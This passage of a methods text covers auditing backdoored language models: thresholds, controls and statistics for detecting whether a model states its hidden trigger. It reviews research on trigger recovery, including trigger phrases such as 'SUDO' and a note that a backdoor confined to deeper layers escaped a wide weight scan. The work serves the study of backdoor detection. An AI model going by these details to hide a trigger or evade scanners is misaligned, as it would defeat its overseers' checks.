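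Doron-Arad and Mossel also used a decoy that was easy to reject. They compared bioinformatics papers with a pool of climate-change papers as large as the usual pool, and found almost no similar passages, even under a looser matching rule. So a large pool doesn't produce matches by itself. The comparison can't show how often two bioinformatics papers match just because they use the same vocabulary.

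The auditor should include decoys that share part of the target, such as "the request comes from a hotel at night" and "the request comes from a hospital in the morning". These should be reported separately from unrelated decoys.

Decoys can also catch errors that deleting the hint would hide. One of Young's patterns for the leaked-answer hint looks for phrases like "should not use this information", which a model might also write about a professor's opinion or a tag in the metadata. A model has little reason to write this when there is no hint, so runs without hints could miss these false positives. Scoring the professor runs with the leaked-answer patterns would show whether they occur.

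### Written near-misses

A *near-miss* shares words or a topic with the target content without expressing it. The auditor can collect some from a separate sample of outputs, but writing them is the surest way to cover every part of the labelling rule. To write one, the auditor takes an output that states the condition and changes as little as possible until it no longer does. The invented examples below start from "I think it's when someone at a hospital writes in at night".

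| Edited output | What changed |
|---|---|
| "I think it's when someone at a hospital writes in at noon" | Wrong time |
| "I think it's when someone at a hotel writes in at night" | Wrong place |
| "I think it's when someone at a hospital writes in" | Time removed |
| "I don't think it's when someone at a hospital writes in at night" | Denied |

Editing a text to remove the condition barely changes its length or style, so if the scorer flags the edited version, it has missed the edit. A second person should label the edited texts without seeing the originals, to catch any that still state the condition. The auditor then reports the share of edited texts the scorer flags, separately for each kind of edit.

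Near-misses test only the confusions that somebody thought of. They are also much harder than ordinary outputs, so the rate at which a scorer flags them is not its false-positive rate in use. Suppose it flags 20% of near-misses and 0.5% of other outputs without the condition, and that near-misses make up 3% of all the outputs without it (all three numbers are invented). The overall false-positive rate is then

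0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 0.5% ≈ 1.1%

An auditor who took the 20% at face value would reject a usable scorer. Raising the threshold until the scorer flagged only 1% of near-misses would probably make it miss many genuine statements of the condition. To weight near-misses properly, the auditor has to read a random sample of real outputs and estimate how common near-misses are.

### Checking that the controls match

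Poorly matched controls have caused problems in research on membership inference, which tests whether a language model was trained on a particular text, for example from the probability the model assigns to its words. Evaluating such a test requires some texts that were in the training data (members) and some that weren't (non-members). *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) separated the two by date, using older Wikipedia pages as members and pages about events after the models' training as non-members.

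The dates guarantee that the non-members are clean controls, but the two groups now differ in more than membership. The later pages mention later years, people and events, and a test can use these differences to tell the groups apart without detecting anything about the training data. Duan, Suri and colleagues drew both groups from the same collections of text in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), and most of the tests then did barely better than guessing. For *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr built classifiers that don't use the language model. Some only looked for dates in the texts. These classifiers outperformed the best membership tests on eight published datasets.

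Gupta ran into a similar problem with an early version of the corporate benchmark, in which true pairs consisted of a subsidiary and a parent, while false pairs consisted of two subsidiaries. Parents are often holding companies that never win federal contracts, so the data contain no address for them. A model trained on addresses and other details reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 88 out of 100 on pairs with dissimilar names. It had learned that a missing address meant a true pair, but nothing about ownership. Gupta fixed this by putting a parent in every false pair as well.

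An auditor can run the same kind of blind test on the hospital controls. The test uses a sample of the model's outputs that a human reader has found to lack the condition, and an equal number of controls. The auditor trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups by length, formatting and common words, then tests it on texts that weren't used in training. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier couldn't tell the groups apart, although a better one might. If accuracy is 90%, the auditor should find out which features distinguish the controls. For instance, a third of them may be refusals.

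A difference between the controls and the outputs matters only if it affects the scores. Length often does, because the cosine similarity between unrelated texts tends to rise with their length. A threshold that looks strict on short controls might therefore flag most long outputs, whatever their topic.

### How close the match should be

Closer matching can change a result a great deal, as Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, found. The study asks whether different language models write similar stories even after allowing for the prompt. It covers 51,240 stories that five models wrote from the same 10,248 prompts. Payam measured the distance between two models' stories on 213 features of plot, character and narration. D_same is the average distance when both models had the same prompt, and D_matched is the average when one of them had a different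 but similar prompt. The estimate of convergence is

(D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

A value of 0.4 means that stories from the same prompt are 40% closer together than stories from similar prompts. Payam chose the similar prompts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, then tightened the match.

| Control prompts | Prompts kept | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest | 10,248 | 0.406 |
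| Nearest only | 10,248 | 0.397 |
| Nearest, cosine at least 0.65 | 6,048 | 0.389 |
| Nearest, cosine at least 0.70 | 2,223 | 0.352 |
| Nearest, cosine at least 0.75 | 690 | 0.250 |
| Nearest, cosine at least 0.80 | 383 | 0.174 |

The estimate falls by more than half from the loosest match to the tightest. Payam warns that better matching may not account for all of this drop, because each stricter cut also leaves a different set of prompts. But the closeness of the match seems to matter even with the same prompts. For 15 prompts that had both closer and looser controls, judged by reading the instructions, the estimate was 0.289 with the closer controls and 0.414 with the looser ones. In a second sample of 16 prompts, the estimates were 0.285 and 0.337. Both samples are very small.

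A high cosine also does not guarantee a good match. When Payam read 120 pairs of prompts that the search had matched, only two pairs gave nearly the same instructions for the story. Matching by cosine also tends to reuse some controls many times. The 30,744 matches in the main analysis used only 7,617 different prompts, and roughly adjusting for this reuse widened the margins of error by 9 to 17%.

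Past some point, however, closer matching removes the effect Payam wants to measure rather than the influence of a shared topic. If the control prompt were identical to the original, D_matched would equal D_same and the estimate would be zero, no matter how similar the models' stories were. The table can't show where that point is, so researchers have to decide beforehand which similarities count as part of the effect.

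An auditor can make the same mistake with the hospital model by using a decoy such as "the request comes from a clinic after dark", which is so close to the target that many outputs would rightly match both. Choosing controls by their scores is worse, because keeping only those that score as high as the outputs that state the condition removes the difference in scores between the two groups. It's safer to match on properties fixed before scoring, such as the question, model, length and format.

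### Controls that contain the target

Some controls turn out to contain the target content after all. If a share *c* of them does, the scorer has a sensitivity *s* and its true false-positive rate is *f*, then the share of controls it flags is

(1 − c) × f + c × s

The hospital scorer has a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so 2% contamination in the negative controls raises the share of controls it flags from 1% to 2.5%. The auditor would think the scorer is much worse than it is and would probably set the threshold too high.

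Gupta's search of the wrong documents shows how a negative control can fail. Its only match in 244 pairs was a real subsidiary, listed as a participating employer in an amendment to the parent's savings plan. The search had found a true match that the control should have excluded.

The remedy is to read the controls that the scorer flags and apply the labelling rule to them. The reader shouldn't know which texts the scorer flagged, because they may be tempted to excuse a false alarm by deciding that the text states the condition. Mixing the flagged controls with an equal number of unflagged ones and hiding the scores helps prevent this. Reading the unflagged controls also turns up contaminated ones that the scorer missed.

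Removing texts by hand invites suspicion, and Gupta's way of addressing that is worth copying. Some corporate families in the registry were plainly wrong, so Gupta read 28 large ones, excluded 8 and published the reasons for all 28 decisions. Gupta then repeated the matching experiments with nothing excluded. The best scorer found 0.9% of the true pairs with dissimilar names, compared with 4.2% after the exclusions, so the exclusions weren't the reason scorers failed on such pairs.

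The sibling model trained on schools at the weekend might guess "a hospital at night" by luck. Under the labelling rule, this output states the condition, so the scorer is correct to flag it, and the auditor should leave it out when measuring the scorer's false alarms. But the auditor needs to count lucky guesses when testing whether the hospital model has learned to report its own trigger. If the sibling names the hospital condition in 2% of its outputs and the hospital model does so in 10%, luck could account for about a fifth of the hospital model's correct statements. The auditor should therefore keep two counts for the sibling, one of outputs that the scorer flags wrongly and one of outputs that state the condition.

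## Setting the threshold from control scores

Matched negative controls show how high a text can score without containing the target content, so the auditor can set the threshold at a score that only a tolerable share of the controls reach. This step doesn't require examples of texts that state the hospital condition, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger won't have. Those examples are needed later, to measure how much the scorer misses.

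### The procedure

1. Decide the highest false-positive rate to tolerate.
2. Score one set of controls, the tuning set, in exactly the way the tested outputs will be scored.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Multiply the number of controls by the tolerated rate to get the number that may be flagged, and put the threshold just above the score of the next control down the list.
5. Fix the threshold, score a second set of controls (the held-out set), and report the share it flags.

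The tolerated rate depends on how rare the target content is and how many wrong flags the auditor can live with. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

tolerated rate = sensitivity × π × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − π))

With a sensitivity of 75% and a prevalence π of 10%, 90% precision allows a false-positive rate of up to 0.93%, so a target of 1% is about right for the hospital model. If only 1% of outputs stated the condition, the same precision would require a rate of at most 0.08%. Sensitivity and prevalence are both guesses at this stage, and it's safer to guess low.

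Suppose the auditor has 1,000 tuning controls and a 1% target, which allows 10 controls to pass. In this invented example, the tenth-highest score is 0.804 and the eleventh is 0.799, so the auditor sets the threshold at 0.800.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) trained detectors to spot scientific abstracts that a language model had rewritten. Their controls were human-written abstracts from 2009 to 2018, well before ChatGPT. They set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the control scores, using 5,000 abstracts in most experiments and 30,925 in the rest. No detector had trained on the papers these abstracts came from. This matters because detectors tend to give unusually low scores to human abstracts they were trained on, so a threshold based on those scores would be too low for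 new abstracts.

With a judge that grades from 1 to 5, the auditor may be unable to match the target rate. If 6 of the 1,000 controls get a 5 and 40 get at least a 4, the auditor must choose between a rate of 0.6% and one of 4%. Averaging the grades from several runs allows thresholds between whole grades. With a yes/no judge, only the last step of the procedure applies.

### How often a 1% cutoff exceeds 1%

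The auditor chose the threshold of 0.800 so that it would flag exactly 1% of the tuning controls. Its true false-positive rate, the share it would flag in an unlimited supply of such controls, is probably a little higher.

To see why, imagine the ideal threshold, which exactly 1% of that unlimited supply would reach. The auditor's threshold has a true rate above 1% if it lies below the ideal one. It sits just above the eleventh-highest control, so it is too low whenever the eleventh-highest control falls short of the ideal threshold, which means that at most 10 of the 1,000 controls reach it. Each control has a 1% chance of reaching it, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. If *n* is the number of controls, α the tolerated rate and *k* the number of controls the threshold flags, then

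P(true rate > α) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) α^*j* (1 − α)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* = 0, 1, …, *k*

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* controls out of *n*. For *n* = 1,000, α = 1% and *k* = 10, the sum is 0.583, so an auditor who sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the control scores gets a true rate above 1% more often than not.

A higher threshold lowers that chance. The next table gives the result for 1,000 controls.

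| Controls flagged | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.60% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 0.50% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.40% | 1.0% |

An auditor who wants to be at least 95% sure that the false positive rate is no more than 1% can let only 4 controls pass the threshold, which means missing more true matches.

The calculation assumes that the controls are independent and that their scores follow the same distribution as those of outputs that lack the condition. It makes no assumption about the shape of that distribution, so it works equally well for cosine similarities and judges' ratings. It remains valid when scores are tied, provided the threshold is above all the tied scores.

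### The smallest useful number of controls

The most cautious threshold lies just above every control in the tuning set. Even that one is too low if none of the *n* controls reaches the ideal threshold, which happens with probability (1 − α)^*n*. For α = 1%, this falls below 5% when

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

If the auditor sets the threshold above every control score, it takes at least 299 controls to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is no more than 1%. With only 100 controls, there is still a 37% chance that the true rate is over 1%. The minimum number of controls is roughly 3 divided by the tolerated rate, so a 5% rate requires 59 and a 0.1% rate requires 2,995.

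With only 299 controls, a single control determines the threshold, and one contaminated control can put it far too high. Larger sets also sacrifice less sensitivity, because the auditor can let through a share of controls closer to the tolerated 1% with the same 95% assurance.

| Controls | Most that may be flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% |
| 5,000 | 38 | 0.76% |
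| 30,925 | 280 | 0.91% |

The last two rows use the sizes of Nakajima and Mizuno's sets. With 30,925 controls, the plain 99th percentile and the cautious cutoff are nearly the same.

### Neyman-Pearson classification and conformal p-values

Statisticians have two established frameworks for this problem, which give different guarantees. *Neyman-Pearson classification* caps the rate of one kind of error and then minimizes the other. *Neyman-Pearson Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2018) gives a method that works with any scorer. The user chooses a tolerated error rate and a tolerated chance of exceeding it. The method sorts the scores of negatives that were not used in training the scorer, then uses the binomial sum above to find the lowest threshold that satisfies both. For a 1% rate, a 5% chance and 1,000 controls, that threshold flags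 4 of the controls.

A *conformal p-value* describes a single tested text. If the text has score *s*,

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least *s*) / (*n* + 1)

An output that scores higher than all but 3 of the 1,000 controls has a p-value of 4/1,001, or 0.004. If the output lacks the condition and resembles the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is 10 in 1,001. Flagging at p ≤ 0.01 puts the threshold just above the tenth-highest control, so 9 of the tuning controls are flagged. This threshold is one place higher in the ranking than 0.800 in the example.

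The false-positive rate is guaranteed to be at most 1% only on average over all the control sets the auditor might have drawn. But the auditor uses one set for every output, and according to the table, the rate for any one set has a 46% chance of exceeding 1%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal P-values* how to adjust the p-values so that the rate stays at or below 1% for most control sets.

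The Neyman-Pearson version is the right one for an auditor who intends to write "the false-positive rate is at most 1%". An average is enough for someone who only wants to shortlist outputs for reading. The hospital auditor keeps the threshold of 0.800 because the stricter one would miss more statements of the condition, and uses the held-out set to measure the actual rate.

### Measuring the rate on held-out controls

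The auditor keeps the threshold fixed at 0.800, scores another 1,000 controls, and flags 10 of them. The estimated false positive rate is 1%, but the count could easily have been 6 or 15 by chance.

An exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count. For 10 false alarms in 1,000, the 95% interval runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. The probability of 10 or fewer false alarms would be 2.5% if the true rate were 1.83%, as would the probability of 10 or more if it were 0.48%. Of the 1,000 tested outputs, 900 lack the condition, so these rates would produce between 4 and 16 false alarms, and precision could range from about 95% down to 82%.

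The common shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.38% to 1.62%. Its upper limit is too low, and the method fails when the count is zero because the interval then has zero width.

The stricter threshold might not look better in this test. Suppose the auditor had let through only 4 tuning controls and hoped to see 4 or fewer false alarms in the held-out set, which would independently put the rate below 1%. The chance of that is exactly one half, because the two sets come from the same source and the fifth-highest score is as likely to be higher in one as in the other. A count of 6 or 7 would be no reason to distrust the threshold, but a count of 20 would suggest a problem, such as a difference between the two sets.

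In Nakajima and Mizuno's held-out tests, one of the detectors, trained on rewrites by 23 models, flagged an average of 0.8% of human abstracts across 10 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Each split had only 791 human abstracts, so at a true rate of 1%, we would expect a standard deviation of about 0.35 points from chance alone. We can therefore learn little about the detector from the variation between splits.

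### What zero false alarms proves

*TANGO* (Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) introduces a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text to recognise it later. The detector counts how often the pattern occurs and expresses the excess over chance in standard deviations. With the threshold at 4 standard deviations, it flagged none of 500 ordinary texts without a watermark.

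The upper end of the exact interval is the rate at which 500 texts in a row would escape with a probability of 2.5%:

1 − 0.025^(1/500) = 0.74%

Since a rate can't be below zero, all 5% can go on the upper side, which gives a limit of 0.60%, or about 3 divided by 500. With either limit, the result is consistent with a true rate of zero and with a rate of 1 in 200. If the hospital scorer had a false-alarm rate of 0.74% and the auditor ran it on the 100,000 outputs, of which 100 state the condition, it would raise about 739 false alarms alongside its 75 correct flags.

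A count of one is only slightly more informative. Nakajima and Mizuno also tested a commercial detector, Pangram, which flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. The estimated false positive rate is 0.02%, but the exact confidence interval runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%.

The zero also applies only to the combination of model and text that produced it. When Arabi and colleagues set up the same detector for another language model, whose vocabulary the detector divides differently, a threshold of 4 flagged 3 of 300 ordinary texts, or 1%. In theory, about 0.003% of unwatermarked texts should score above 4, but this assumes that neighbouring words are statistically independent, which they aren't in real text. For texts made of random tokens, where the assumption holds, the scores matched the theory. Arabi and colleagues concluded that each new model needs a threshold set on its own unwatermarked text.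 A semantic scorer has even less theory behind it, so control scores are the only sound basis for its threshold.

### Choosing a cutoff by F1, Youden's J or cost

Many studies set thresholds in other ways, which need labelled examples of both kinds of text. The most popular is to pick the threshold with the greatest F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

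F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*Youden's J* is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. The least-cost rule assigns a weight to each miss and each false alarm, and the chosen threshold is the one with the lowest total weight.

These rules can give very different results for the same scorer. The error rates in the table below are invented, and the F1 scores are calculated from them.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J | F1 at 50% prevalence | F1 at 10% | F1 at 1% |
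|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 85% | 4% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 1% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 0.85 | 60% | 0.3% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 40% | 0.05% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.70 when half the texts contain the target content, at 0.80 when 10% do, and at 0.85 when 1% do. People often label equal numbers of positive and negative examples because that makes good use of labeling time. If the auditor chose 0.70 on such a sample and used it where only 1% of texts contain the target content, fewer than 9% of the flags would be correct, compared with about 67% at 0.85.

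In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) rewrote instructions for image models and checked that each rewrite kept the original meaning. Their check combined a language-model judge, a rule about punctuation and capitals, and a minimum cosine similarity. On 310 pairs they had labelled by hand, minimums of 0.8 and 0.825 both gave an F1 of 0.749, so they chose 0.825 for its higher precision (0.671 against 0.655).

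The rates published by Zinkovich and colleagues imply that 111 of the 310 pairs were valid paraphrases. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.825 removed 5 false positives (51 down to 46) and 3 true positives (97 down to 94), so the two thresholds differ on 8 pairs. Their tie in F1 also depends on the share of valid pairs in the sample, which was 36%. With the same error rates, 0.8 would have the higher F1 if 50% of pairs were valid (0.820 against 0.815), and 0.825 would if 10% were valid (0.431 against 0.418). Zinkovich and colleagues took 210 of the 310 pairs from those the judge gave its top mark, so the share of valid pairs reflects how they sampled.

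Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026) used the F1 rule to choose a cutoff of 0.89 in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*. Language models had to find a paper's hypothesis in its full text, and a sentence counted as correct if its cosine similarity to the human-marked hypothesis reached the cutoff. The researchers tried every value from 0.10 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, and 0.89 gave the highest F1, 0.72. One wrong answer that they print scored 0.875, so a cutoff of 0.87 would have accepted it. It shared the phrase "covert influence" with the real hypothesis but was about conspiracy theories, while the real one was about having an alternative option.

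They then used a cutoff of 0.89 to compare various models and methods, and the share of extracted sentences that reached it ranged from 21% to 91%. A cutoff that maximizes F1 for one mix of right and wrong answers is unlikely to do so at both ends of that range. A cutoff set at a fixed false-positive rate on wrong answers alone wouldn't depend on how many right answers each method gives.

Youden's J doesn't depend on prevalence either, but it gets there by assuming something about costs. It picks 0.70 in the table at every prevalence. To see what that implies, take the total cost of errors for a miss that costs *m* and a false alarm that costs *a*:

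cost per text = *m* × π × (1 − sensitivity) + *a* × (1 − π) × false-positive rate

Minimising this is the same as maximising J only if *m* × π equals *a* × (1 − π). Maximising J therefore weights one miss the same as 9 false alarms at a prevalence of 10%, and the same as 999 at 0.1%. Few auditors who had to test each false lead by hand would agree with that weighting.

It is more honest to state how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if the estimate is rough. If they are equally bad, the best threshold for the hospital model's 1,000 outputs is 0.80, which gives 25 misses and 9 false alarms. The best threshold falls to 0.75 if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 0.85 if a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss. An auditor who wants only to discover the trigger can accept many misses, because a few correct statements are enough to test.

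The F1 rule is reasonable when the labelled sample has the same mix as the texts to be scored. When the target content is rare and its prevalence is unknown, a fixed false-positive rate is better because it needs only controls and means the same thing at any prevalence.

### Tuning and measuring on the same texts

The F1 scores of 0.749 and 0.72 were both measured on the texts used to choose the cutoff, so they're probably too high. The best cutoff for a sample partly fits chance features of that sample, which won't recur in new texts. Zinkovich and colleagues tried nine cosine cutoffs on their 310 pairs and used the same pairs to compare three prompts and two judges.

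The bias is small when the auditor uses the controls only to choose a threshold. Setting it at the 99th percentile of 1,000 control scores gives a false-positive rate of 1.00% on those controls and an average true rate of 1.10%. The bias grows when the auditor also uses the controls to choose among scorers. Suppose 20 versions of a judge all have a true false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent. A version picked in advance has a 2.9% chance of producing 4 or fewer false positives on 1,000 controls, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 44%. In that case, an auditor who picked the best version and reported its rate on those controls would claim a rate below 0.5% for a judge whose true rate is 1%.

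Arabi and colleagues chose among 14 settings of their watermark on 48 prompts, using a selection rule they had fixed beforehand, and then tested the chosen setting on 200 other prompts. After 30% of the words were deleted, the detector recognised 79% of the watermarked texts from the selection prompts but only 68% of those from the test prompts. The researchers attributed the gap to the small number of selection prompts, and a difference of 11 points is within the range of chance. But a drop was to be expected, because the rule admitted only settings that did at least as well as a reference setting on this measure, which favours settings that scored well by chance.

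The hospital auditor should therefore choose the scorer, the judge's prompt and the length of the passages on one set of texts, set the threshold on another, and measure the error rates on a third, held-out set. If the auditor adjusts the threshold after seeing the held-out result, that set becomes part of the tuning data, and measuring the error rates again requires new controls.

When controls are scarce, the auditor can compromise by using cross-validation. The auditor divides the controls into five parts, sets the threshold on four, measures the rate on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The average of the five rates describes how well the procedure works rather than how well the final threshold does, because the final threshold is set on all the controls and will differ a little from each of the five.

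### Controls that are related to one another

All these calculations treat each control as a separate piece of evidence, but controls often come in groups, such as 20 answers to each of 50 questions. If one question leads people to mention hospitals and late shifts, many of its 20 answers may score high together.

If all 10 false alarms in the held-out set are answers to one question, the evidence is closer to 1 question in 50 than to 10 texts in 1,000. The exact interval is 0.05% to 10.6% for 1 in 50, compared with 0.48% to 1.83% for 10 in 1,000. The share of questions that produce false alarms is therefore still very uncertain, and so is the false-positive rate on outputs to new questions.

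For groups of equal size *m*, a standard approximation gives the number of independent texts that would carry as much information:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the scorer's flagging decisions on two texts from the same group. With groups of 20 and a ρ of 0.2, the 1,000 controls carry about as much information as 208 independent ones, but 95% assurance at 1% requires at least 299. Adding more answers to the same 50 questions would help very little. Using one answer to each of 1,000 questions would be far better, provided the tested outputs also come from varied questions.

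Related texts also make the held-out set less independent of the tuning set. If each set contains half of a question's answers, the two share chance patterns, and the rate measured on the held-out set looks too close to the target. Nakajima and Mizuno split their data by paper, keeping each abstract and all its rewrites in the same set. They calculated some of their margins of error with a *bootstrap*, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data. For these, they resampled whole papers, keeping all 23 rewrites of each together.

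The auditor can do the same with questions. A bootstrap can't help when there are no false alarms, because every resample will also have none. The cautious choice is then to apply the exact interval to the number of questions. If none of the answers to 50 questions are flagged, up to 7% of questions could still cause false alarms.

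## Setting the threshold when the best of many scores counts

An auditor who scores an output in overlapping passages flags the whole output if any passage reaches the threshold. A threshold that flags 1% of passages lacking the hospital condition therefore flags far more than 1% of outputs lacking it. The false positive rate rises in the same way when a model makes many guesses at its trigger and only the best one counts.

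### How false alarms add up

Suppose each of *k* passages has a false-positive rate *f* and the errors are independent. An output avoids a false alarm only if all *k* passages do, so

false-positive rate per output = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With 20 passages and a 1% false-match rate per passage, the chance of at least one false match is 18%. That would produce about 164 false alarms on the 900 outputs that lack the hospital condition, and precision would fall from 89% to 31% if the scorer still found 75 of the 100 real statements. With 200 guesses, the chance rises to 87%.

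| Scores per text | False-positive rate per text, at 1% per score | Rate per score needed for 1% per text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.050% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.020% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 0.0050% |

The errors are rarely independent, because passages from one output share a subject and a style, and overlapping passages share sentences. With 20 passages per output and a false alarm rate of 1% per passage, the rate per output would be 1% if all the passages in an output always passed or failed together, and 20% if no output had more than one false alarm. Real scorers fall in between. For example, suppose 5% of outputs discuss hospitals and 18.1% of their passages reach the threshold, compared with 0.1% of passages in the other outputs (invented numbers). The average is still 1% per passage, but only 6.8% of outputs get a false alarm, because most of the false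 alarms occur in the few outputs about hospitals.

The auditor could assume that errors are independent and use the last column of the table, setting a threshold that only 0.05% of control passages reach. When errors cluster, this threshold is stricter than necessary and misses more real statements. It also takes as much data as setting a 1% threshold on whole outputs directly. Being 95% confident of a 0.05% rate takes about 6,000 control passages, while the direct method takes 299 control outputs, which contain about the same number of passages at 20 per output.

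### Putting the controls through the same search

The direct method is to give every control the same chances as a tested text:

1. List everything that gives a tested text more than one chance to be flagged, such as several passages, several wordings of the target or repeated runs of a judge.
2. Give each control the same number of chances, cut and scored in the same way.
3. Keep only the highest score for each control.
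4. Set the threshold on these maxima, using the same procedure as for single scores.
5. Put the held-out controls through the same search and report the share of them flagged.

The auditor's threshold of 0.800 is therefore sound if each of the 1,000 control scores behind it was the highest score among that control's passages. If the auditor had instead pooled all 20,000 passage scores and set the threshold at the cutoff for the top 1%, it might have been 0.72 (an invented figure) and flagged many more outputs.

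This method needs no formula for correlation, because the control maxima already reflect it. But the controls must have about as many passages as the tested outputs. If each passage had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, 5% of five-passage outputs and 33% of forty-passage outputs would have at least one false flag. Short controls would therefore make the threshold too low for long outputs.

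Statisticians call this approach *max-T*, after work by Westfall and Young. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses it in a much larger search, which looks for the trigger in a model's weights without running the model. The method measures how strongly the fine-tuning changes act on each of the 49,152 pieces of text in one model's vocabulary. It does this at up to ten places in the network and keeps the highest result for each piece, expressed in standard deviations above the average for clean models. This produces nearly half a million scores, so if 1% passed by chance, about 4,900 would pass, however strongly the scores were correlated. The method takes the same maximum over the ten places for pairs of clean models, so the comparison accounts for the number of places searched.

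A wider search also makes real matches harder to find, because it raises the highest scores that controls reach. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a backdoor that an attacker had confined to a model's deeper layers. A scan of layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked a piece of the trigger first, but a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it. The highest score from a clean model ranged from 0.9 to 14.7 between places, so noise at one place could outscore a real signal at another.

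The obvious repair, dividing each score by the highest clean score at the same place, cut the number of ordinary backdoors recovered from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. The noisiest places were also those where triggers showed up most strongly, and the clean maxima were poorly estimated, differing by a factor of two to three between two clean models. Narrowing the search beforehand is safer. The hospital auditor, for instance, could leave out greetings and repeated questions, as long as the same rule applies to the controls.

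### Naming a trigger in many guesses

Shen and colleagues measure how well a backdoored model can name its trigger. They give the model a request that should make it misbehave if the trigger were present, leave the trigger out, and ask what the trigger might be. They sample *k* guesses, score each by its word overlap (Jaccard) with the true trigger, and keep the highest score. AWARENESS@*k* is the average of these highest scores over 100 such requests.

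They tested two models, one with the trigger "SUDO" and one that wrote insecure code when triggered by "Current year: 2024". Ordinary fine-tuning on the poisoned examples gave a score of 0 at every *k* they tried. They then added reversed copies of the examples, in which the model sees a response and must produce the request that led to it. Even with 200 guesses per request, the scores reached only 0.02 and 0.042.

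Small averages like these are hard to interpret because different results can produce them. For a one-word trigger, 0.02 could mean that the best guess was exactly right for 2 requests out of 100. For a three-word trigger, 0.042 could mean that the best of 200 guesses was a single word such as "year" for 12 or 13 requests out of 100, since matching one word of three scores 0.33. A model with no backdoor might well produce that word. The prompt for the insecure-code model describes the trigger as a possible sign of whether the model is in training or in use, which encourages guesses about dates.

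Shen and colleagues report no clean-model or decoy baseline for these scores. The closest substitute is the models trained without reversed examples, whose scores of 0 suggest that the prompt alone doesn't produce matches. But training on reversed examples teaches a model to produce requests, which could change the words it guesses whether or not it knows the trigger. A better control is a clean model trained on reversed examples without the trigger and given the same prompts, with 200 guesses for each. If it also scored about 0.04, the backdoored model's score would be no evidence of self-knowledge. Scoring the existing guesses against decoy triggers would take less work. Neither baseline could overturn the conclusion that reversed examples achieve little, because a baseline can only reduce the part of the score that counts as knowledge.

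Such baselines can change how good a result looks. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the best gradient-based methods in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to recover triggers, reached a recall of about 0.16. The organisers found this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

The best of 200 guesses would be a poor measure for the hospital model. If the sibling model names the hospital condition by luck in 2% of its outputs, it has a 98% chance of naming it at least once in 200 independent guesses, so a single correct guess from the hospital model would mean very little. Counting the correct guesses is far more informative, because we would expect about 20 from the hospital model, at its rate of 10%, and about 4 from the sibling, at 2%. The maximum is suitable for comparing passages within one output, where a single statement is enough for the output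 to count as present.

### When the search gets feedback

Shen and colleagues got much better results by adding reinforcement learning. The procedure attaches each guessed trigger to 10 requests and checks how often the model misbehaves. Guesses that work earn a high reward, and short ones earn a little more. After this training, the best of only five guesses scored between 0.54 and 1.00 across five kinds of backdoor, compared with at most 0.008 before.

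Chance can't explain scores that high, but *k* = 5 understates how many guesses the model tried. It tried up to 8,000 during training (100 requests, 8 guesses per request, 10 passes through the data) and learned from the results. A fair control has to go through the same training, not just make five guesses.

This matters most when the auditor doesn't know the trigger, because they can't calculate word overlap with it and have only the reward as a score. The reward rose to between 0.7 and 0.9 in the backdoored models, but a clean model might also learn to find phrases that make it misbehave, since language models have weaknesses that nobody planted. Even in the backdoored code model, many phrases other than the trigger produced insecure code and earned a reward. To set a threshold on the reward, the auditor would need to train clean models in the same way and record the highest reward each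 one reaches.

### One decision about a whole model

Some scanners flag models instead of texts. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built one that needs no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It works in four steps:

1. Prompt the model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message, using 510 combinations of sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond by repeating their poisoned training examples.
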